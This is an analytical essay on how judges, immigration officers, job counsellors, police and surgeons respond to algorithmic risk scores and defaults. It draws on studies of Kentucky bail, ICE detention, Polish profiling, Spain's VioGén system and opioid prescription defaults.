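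Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Officers used the same 12-question checklist throughout. A pending case added seven points, for example, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction added two. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the point total.

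The law recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for low- and moderate-risk defendants took effect on 8 June 2011. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The legislature was asking for a big change, because about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. A recommendation that matched what judges were already doing would have applied to risk scores below 4 instead of below 14.

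Albright used the high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation in either period, as a control group. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the control group's change from the change in the group that the policy affected. By this measure, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about half.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. They did so before it took effect, but Albright had less than three months of data from that period, because Kentucky had changed its checklist in March. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in who was arrested wouldn't look like a change in how judges treated defendants.

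Her other method compares defendants close to the cutoff. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 are much alike, but judges received a recommendation of lenient bail only for those with 13. After the law took effect, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant lenient bail just below the cutoff than just above it.

Part of that gap has other causes. Judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the cutoff, and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities, leaves an effect of about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Of defendants who scored 14 points, 16% received lenient bail, so this is an increase of roughly 40%.

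### Judges who hadn't been using the scores

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which officers could previously leave out of the call. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the risk level only when the recommendations began, in which case part of the effect came from new information.

To estimate how often that happened, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Any gap in judges' decisions across that line reflects their use of the label.

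| Gap in lenient bail, in percentage points | Between low and moderate risk | Between moderate and high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| After the law | 9.9 | 12.7 |

Before the law, the gap between low and moderate risk was already about 80% of its later size, which suggests that judges used the labels in about 80% of cases. The gap would have been much smaller if they had seldom used them. After adjusting for the other 20% of cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation on marginal cases is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%.

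The lower end of that range depends heavily on the 80%, which comes from a comparison with less than three months of earlier data. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same formula would put the lower end at about zero.

Albright's other check, which doesn't depend on this estimate, looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero, meaning no convictions, no missed court dates and no pending cases. Any judge could tell from the phone call that they were low risk, so the label would have added almost nothing. Judges had already been granting lenient bail to 66% of them, and the rate rose by about 15 points relative to high-risk defendants. High-risk defendants are a poor match for this group, so some other part of the law could have affected the two groups differently. But better information about risk is very unlikely to explain the rise.

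Officials also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which arithmetic mistakes made some recommendations too high or too low and affected the sentences judges gave. Unlike the Kentucky judges, who had no new calculation to rely on, these judges may simply have trusted the arithmetic.

### Blame, effort or respect for the legislature

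Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' personal liability, by which she means damage to their reputations more than lawsuits. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. But if the judge sets bail that a defendant can't pay, the defendant stays in jail, and nobody can show that he would have behaved well if released.

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 15% chance of committing a crime or missing court if released. She rates the downside of requiring money bail as 1 and the blame for a release that goes wrong as 8. The expected blame is 1.2, which is greater than 1, so she requires bail. If the legislature's recommendation removes a quarter of the blame, the expected blame falls to 0.9 and she releases him without bail, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

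This differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which errors made against a recommendation carry an extra loss. In Kentucky, a judge who erred by going against the recommendation detained someone needlessly, and nobody could see that error. Blame could therefore affect decisions mainly by making release safer for the judge.

Albright's data count against the theory that recommendations matter only as information, but they don't show that blame is the other reason they matter, because her model includes only one alternative to information. Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's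 risk assessment.

The effort of overriding the recommendation probably explains little of its effect. A judge only had to give a reason to the officer already on the phone, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. But having to justify the decision at all may have influenced judges, as having to justify antibiotics in writing seems to have influenced doctors. A judge who had always required money bail from first-time shoplifters might have struggled to say why. Albright's estimate includes any effect of this requirement.

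Implied endorsement is harder to rule out. The legislature gave judges no new information about any defendant, but it did show them that the state wanted fewer people to face money bail. A judge could have found that persuasive, or felt bound to respect a statute, without worrying about blame. The results for the obviously low-risk defendants fit this explanation at least as well as one based on blame. These defendants were the least likely to embarrass a judge, so protection from blame should have mattered least in their cases, yet lenient bail rose by about as many percentage points for them as for everyone else. This evidence isn't decisive, because the size of the rise also depends on how many judges were already close to changing their minds.

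A recommendation can protect a judge only if the public respects its source. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

Elections are a better test because they change how much blame a judge risks without changing the algorithm, the effort of overriding it or who endorses it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) barely changed, so the extra compliance doesn't seem to have made decisions more accurate.

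The election result fits the blame explanation well, but judges may have been avoiding risky releases in general rather than relying on the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches, and a judge who becomes stricter will agree with more recommendations to detain even if she ignores them. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff for a recommendation to detain. If judges use the recommendation to deflect blame, the difference in detention rates between these groups should widen before an election.

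### When the tool could no longer recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains some people while the authorities decide whether to deport them. Since 2013 its officers have used software that rates each person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public, then recommends what to do. The officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, giving reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision (Koulish and Evans 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*).

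In February 2015 ICE stopped the software from recommending release on bond. On 5 June 2017 it also removed outright release, so the software could recommend only detention without bond or referral to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the 2017 change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before.

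Officers' trust in the software's accuracy does not explain this well. An officer who judged the software by its results would have had reason to doubt it once it stopped recommending release even for the people it rated lowest risk.

Effort doesn't explain officers' earlier behaviour either. Before June 2017 they overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and recommendations to detain almost never, although they had to give reasons in both cases. They seem to have preferred detention or feared being blamed for a release. Many would probably have detained the same people with no recommendation, so their near-perfect compliance with recommendations to detain greatly overstates the software's influence, and the fall in releases is better evidence of that influence.

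That fall may have had other causes, such as enforcement policy. A new administration had taken office in January 2017, and Koulish and Evans found that officers in the New York area began departing from the software's recommendations in February. Hausman's method partly addresses this problem, because pressure that had been building since February would have reduced releases both before and after 5 June, without causing a sudden drop on that date. The method can't rule out something else that happened at the same time, such as an instruction to officers accompanying the update.

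The February shift also suggests that ICE partly changed the software to fit its officers' decisions. Koulish and Evans say the June update formalised what officers had begun to do, and that an earlier revision, in December 2013, responded to supervisors' disagreements with the recommendations. Using 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, Koulish (2019) also found that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool. If an agency keeps adjusting its recommendations to match its officers' decisions, compliance will rise even if officers ignore the software.

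ICE changed the flight-risk scores in the same update as the release option. Unlike in Kentucky, the prediction changed along with the recommendation, so Hausman couldn't measure the two effects separately. The software also began referring two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Many cases that would once have reached a supervisor without a recommendation now came with a recommendation to detain.

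Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, so the drop in releases reflects the decisions of both. An officer who expects her supervisor to reverse a release has little reason to order one, whatever she thinks of the software. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode recommendations to detain. They may have complied because they took the software's recommendations as instructions from the agency.

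### Frequent overrides and large effects

Research by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, on the same Kentucky law appears to contradict Albright's. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years, the share was lower than before the reform.

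The two studies mostly measure different things. Albright counted judges' first decisions about money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac counted defendants who got out. Many people pay their bail, and Kentucky judges can reconsider if a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours. When a judge waives bail for someone who would have paid it, the number of lenient decisions goes up but the number of people in jail stays the same.

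Stevenson and Albright largely agree about judges' decisions. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, close to Albright's figure of 15. If 13 more defendants in every 100 avoided money bail but only four more got out, about nine of those 13 would have got out anyway. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not cover the same defendants.

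Stevenson and Doleac also found that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it for more than 70% of defendants, and others almost never did. Albright's averages show how judges could override the recommendation so often and still be strongly influenced by it.

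| For every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law | Number |
|---|---|
| Lenient bail that judges would have granted anyway | 31 |
| Lenient bail because of the law | 15 |
| Money bail despite the recommendation | 54 |

Judges overrode more than half of the recommendations, yet the law increased the use of lenient bail by 15 percentage points, or about half. The 46% compliance rate is three times that effect. The 15 points include any effect of making judges consider the scores, so the effect of the recommendations alone may be smaller.

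By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in release without bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were returning to their old ways. Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced the checklist with another tool, so her estimates cover only the first two years.

The fading counts against the blame explanation, since a judge could still have pointed to the legislature in 2016. Perhaps judges found that this protected them from blame less than they had hoped, or they gave the legislature's message less weight once it was no longer news. The new tool may also have contributed. By contrast, the opioid default in the Bronx still had an effect after 18 months. A pre-filled number appears on every prescription, whereas a recommendation over the phone only has an effect if the judge still cares about it.

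In 2002 Virginia adopted a tool to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders at lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail to a lighter sentence such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted fell from 34% to 33%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

Judges' concern about blame may help explain why Virginia differed from Kentucky. Virginia used the tool only for offenders whom its sentencing guidelines already recommended for prison or jail, so a judge who ignored the tool could still point to an official recommendation, one that was safer for her reputation. Some judges may also have lacked alternatives to jail, though Stevenson and Doleac found low diversion rates even in many of the most populous counties.

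Jail populations fell sharply in New Jersey after a reform that included risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges and that two successive governors supported the reform, while Kentucky's judges have to win elections. But New Jersey made many other changes to bail at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether judges who override know better

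Judges might often override an algorithm because they have information about the defendant that it lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk report that recommends release or detention. The judges detained about 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, and released more than half of those it recommended for detention.

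These judges seem far more willing than Kentucky's to follow advice to release, but part of the difference comes from how the studies treat money bail. The Kentucky studies count it as an override, while the study of this city counts a defendant as released if his bail is low enough to get him out. The judges here set money bail in about 47% of cases, although the algorithm never recommended it. Since the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, judges must have set money bail for more than a third of the people it recommended for release.

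The judges responded to the algorithm. Their release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. The risk category on the report also changed there, so the drop combines the effects of the prediction and the recommendation. In Kentucky, about half of a similar gap existed before recommendations were introduced.

To find out whether overrides improved decisions, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigns its 60 or so bail judges to shifts almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' cases therefore give some idea of how the people detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being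 lenient.

By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. The misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. These figures depend on the extrapolation from lenient judges. If the researchers had instead assumed only the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

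Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants. If judges had followed it as far as its accuracy warranted, those who added least to it would have overridden it least. The results therefore suggest that trust in accuracy explains little of the difference between judges. The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

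The less skilled judges also reacted more strongly to hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Afterward, they became much more likely to detain unrelated defendants whom the algorithm rated low risk. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to an event that gave the judges almost no information about the next defendant. Albright suggests that it could also reflect fear of blame, if such arrests draw public attention to lenient judges. Either way, these judges overrode more recommendations even though the algorithm's accuracy and the effort of overriding it had not changed.

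## Override rates and interviews from systems in use

Judges in Kentucky overrode about two-thirds of recommendations to release defendants without money bail, and clinicians dismiss most alerts. Job counsellors in Poland overrode fewer than one recommendation in 100. Such a low rate isn't enough to prove that staff let the software decide for them, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. Interviews can suggest why people comply, if the people interviewed know what influenced them.

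### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each with access to different kinds of help. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports that about two-thirds of people were placed in the second profile, which offered the most support. Around 30% were placed in the third, which offered very little in practice. The few remaining were placed in the first, for people likely to find work quickly. After a defeat in the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

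The software calculated each profile from 24 items. It took eight of them, including age and length of unemployment, from the job centre's records. The counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from lists of answers that the unemployed person couldn't see.

A counsellor who disagreed with the profile could change it, but she had to type a justification, and an on-screen warning reminded her that the system recorded every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. The figure comes from a 2015 labour ministry letter to job centre directors, so it covers only the system's early period. AlgorithmWatch gives a similar figure of just under one in 100.

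Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with the 0.58% rate because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each, so a typical counsellor would change one or two profiles. The counsellors who had ever overridden the software knew how to do it and were sometimes willing, but if all counsellors handled similar numbers of people, they did so in only about 1.2% of cases.

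Lack of time is one likely reason for the low override rate. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and the following year 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Typing a one-minute justification would have made the average interview about a fifth longer. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned their decision. Having to justify a change made overriding slower and riskier, so the low rate can't show whether time or fear of repercussions mattered more.

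Trust in the software's accuracy is a less convincing explanation. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These were the offices' views, and individual counsellors may have viewed profiling more favourably. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm and still reluctant to override it.

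The override rate leaves out much of the counsellors' influence, because they supplied most of the answers behind each profile. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever score the software produced.

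A counsellor who chooses her answers to get a particular profile doesn't need to override the result, and the record shows her accepting a recommendation she arranged herself. The 2022 study found that counsellors did work around the algorithm without openly correcting it, so the 0.58% counts only open disagreement.

### Spain's risk scores for partner violence

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version introduced in 2019. An officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software assigned one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The officer could raise the level but not lower it. According to Eticas, officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases.

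Eticas takes that figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also dates it to 2014. Spanish officials gave the same figure, about 95%, in a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The officials may have had newer data or may have been repeating the 2014 result.

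The system changed again on 30 June 2025, when an order from Spain's interior ministry brought in a new protocol (Ministerio del Interior, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad*, 2025). The ministry's statistics for October 2025 list four risk levels, with "low" now the lowest (Ministerio del Interior, *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén*, 2025). Officers may change scores more or less often under the new protocol than they did in 2014.

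If officers can only raise a score, the record doesn't show the cases in which they think it is too high. Suppose an officer would raise the score for four women out of 100 and lower it for eight. The software allows only the four increases, so she appears to agree with it in 96 cases when she agrees in only 88.

This rule may not have applied when researchers counted the 95%. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case that led to a court ruling against the interior ministry in September 2020. The software had rated a woman's risk as low, and officers of the Guardia Civil, a national police force, reduced it to "not appreciated" without further enquiries. Either the rule was different at the time or the officers found a way around it.

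Raising a score also creates work for the police. Under the 2019 version, they had to reassess a low-risk case within 60 days, a medium-risk case within 30 and a high-risk case within seven, and higher levels brought more police protection. Changing the level takes a few seconds, but most of the effort of overriding comes afterwards. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the automatic score more when their workload grew during the Covid-19 pandemic. This is consistent with the extra work discouraging overrides, but the pandemic may also have changed which cases reached the police.

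Officers may also trust the score because they seldom see it fail. The Star reports that 14% of women rated low risk and about 8% of those rated negligible reported further harm. An officer who accepts a low rating will hear of no further harm in about 86 of 100 cases, although some women may be harmed without reporting it. But in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating.

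Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let the system decide for them. That may be true of some officers, but others may have kept the score because it matched their own assessment.

### How much compliance there is to explain

The following numbers are invented. Staff at an agency handle 100 cases and override the software in five, so their compliance rate is 95%. The table shows how many of those 95 decisions the recommendation may have changed, depending on how often staff would have made the same decision without it.

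| Cases in which staff would have agreed unaided | Cases in which they complied | Cases left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95 | 15 |
| 94 | 95 | 1 |

The agency's override records would be identical in both rows. In the first row, effort, endorsement, fear of blame and trust together must explain 15 decisions. In the second, they must explain only one, and the software makes almost no difference. The calculation assumes that nobody who would have reached the same decision without the software overrides the recommendation after seeing it.

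A crude calculation for Poland suggests that between almost none and about 45 of every 100 profiles might have been different without the recommendation. A counsellor who assigned profiles at random, in the same proportions as the software, would have matched it about 54% of the time, mainly because two-thirds of people belonged to one profile. Real counsellors had met the person, so they would presumably have matched the software more often than that.

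To narrow that range, an agency has to record what staff think before they see the recommendation. In Poland, the counsellor would have had to choose a profile before filling in the questionnaire, since she could otherwise adjust her answers to fit.

Recording a first judgement can change the final one, though. Staff may become attached to their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists seemed to, and then follow the recommendation less often than colleagues who see it from the start.

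An agency could avoid this problem by asking for a first judgement only in a random sample of cases. If 80% of first judgements in the sample match the recommendation, and 95% of final decisions in the other cases match it, the recommendation accounts for a net difference of 15 percentage points. This works only if staff take the first judgement seriously, and they may not if they know the software is about to give them an answer. The difference would also not show why people changed their minds.

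### What surgeons said about the default dose

*Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews in which Michigan surgeons explained why they follow defaults. It covers 16 of the 20 eligible doctors, 11 of them residents. The interviews took place in October 2021, a year after the hospital lowered the default from 30 opioid doses to 12 without announcing the new number.

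The doctors gave two main reasons for keeping the default, one of which was ease. One resident said that colleagues would keep it because they were hurrying between operations, and another said that the team could do 15 tonsillectomies in a day.

The other reason was implied endorsement, which means that people take a default as a sign of what is expected. One resident said the default made prescribing easier and also made doctors think it was the right amount for the operation, adding, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Epic is the company that makes the hospital's record software, but the hospital's own doctors had chosen the 12 doses. Another resident assumed, correctly in this case, that the people behind the order set had thought about it and used data.

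Senior doctors were more guarded. One wanted to know whether a default came from someone who understood how much patients used or from "an IT person in Wisconsin". Another felt unaffected by defaults but thought they guided busy residents. Yet three of the five senior doctors had written at least one prescription for 12 doses after the change.

None of the 16 interviewees had noticed the new default, although ten had written at least one prescription for exactly 12 doses. Several of these ten believed the change had not affected how much they prescribed. They were probably wrong, because hardly any prescriptions had been for 12 doses before the change. One senior doctor accepted that the default had made a difference, but said it had done so without their knowledge.

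The failure to notice is less striking for some of the residents. They spent only three months at a time on the paediatric service, and some had not used both versions of the order set, so they could not have noticed that the 30 was gone. But the interviewers cite a similar result from a 2019 study by Zivin and others. After two health systems introduced a default of 15 doses, most of the prescribers interviewed were unaware of it and believed that it had not changed their behaviour.

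### Why people misreport their reasons

If doctors can be wrong about whether a default affected them, they can also be wrong about how. A surgeon who keeps the default of 12 may feel only that the number looks right. If an interviewer asks her a year later why she kept it, she has to work out a likely reason, and "I was busy" is plausible whether or not it is true.

Some of the surgeons seem to have been explaining how defaults work in general more than recalling a particular decision. One resident called defaults "sticky", as in "any other behavioral intervention", and others described what their colleagues would do. These comments may be accurate, but a doctor who had never used the order set could have made them.

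The interviewer had led the study of the new default, and the doctors knew who would be asking the questions. They may have been more willing to praise defaults to him than to someone with no stake in the result.

Experiments show the same gap between what people report and what they do. The reasons people gave in the light-bulb study did not predict their choices, and Levy's participants misjudged how the pre-filled labels had affected them.

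### Judges who ignored their tool

The reasons people give for rejecting a tool are not always about its accuracy. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania, where courts had been told to consult a new risk tool at sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some didn't know their courts were supposed to be using it.

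Before the tool came into use, activists, lawyers and academics persuaded the state's sentencing commission to hide the risk scores from judges. Judges saw only an instruction to order additional information about low- and high-risk defendants, usually a background report. In many counties these reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and preparing one could take 60 days. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

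Most of the judges worried about racial bias or about reducing people to a formula, but Pruss found that these were secondary reasons for ignoring the tool. Most wanted more data when sentencing, and even judges who described themselves as "cheerleaders" for risk assessment dismissed this tool. She concludes that how the courts designed and introduced it explains the resistance better than distrust of algorithms does.

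The judges' reasons are also self-reported, and a judge may find it easier to call a tool unhelpful than to admit that she dislikes being told what to do. One said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But the sentencing commission's own early analysis gives some support to their account of what they did, because it also found that the tool had no impact.

### Where records and interviews agree

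The table compares the three groups of professionals whose interviews can be set beside some record of what they did.

| | If the professional does nothing | Departures from the recommendation | What interviewees said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish counsellors | The calculated profile stands | 0.58% | Critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it |
| Michigan surgeons using the order set | The prescription is for 12 doses | 48% | The default is easy to keep and signals what is expected |
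| Pennsylvania judges | Nobody orders a report | No rate, but judges mostly ignored it | The tool is unhelpful, though more data would be welcome |

Stated trust did not predict compliance in these cases. The Polish counsellors followed an algorithm they criticised, while Pennsylvania judges who liked risk assessment in general ignored the tool they had. The default was a better guide, since doing nothing meant following the algorithm in Poland and ignoring it in Pennsylvania. This is only suggestive, because the jobs were so different. The counsellors had supervisors who could question a change, while the judges were elected officials with far more independence.

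The most consistent finding is that effort affected whether people followed recommendations. Polish counsellors had a few minutes for each person and rarely made changes that required a written justification, and surgeons described hurrying between operations. Effort discouraged compliance in Pennsylvania, where following the recommendation meant extra work and judges saw no point in ordering a report that would take weeks.

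Only the surgeons' interviews clearly show endorsement of a default. Override records can't confirm that doctors agree with the number they keep. Many surgeons said they supported the new default more once they learned it came from patients' reports of how many doses they had taken. To test for endorsement, a hospital could show that explanation beside the default to a random half of its doctors and see whether they keep the number more often than the other half.

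Monitoring seems to make some professionals resist software and others accept its output. Pruss cites research by Sarah Brayne on Los Angeles police and by Angèle Christin on prosecutors and judges, in which professionals resisted software partly because managers could use it to watch their performance. In Poland, knowing that the system recorded every change seems to have discouraged counsellors from overriding it. The difference may lie in what the software recorded. Counsellors could avoid attention by accepting the profile, but police officers who feared surveillance could avoid it only by not using the software.

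Interviews are most useful for finding causes that override records don't show, such as the 60-day wait for a report or a list of answers that leaves out homelessness. They are much less reliable for measuring how much each cause matters. The Michigan researchers discovered the surgeons' mistake only because they could compare what the surgeons said with what they had prescribed.
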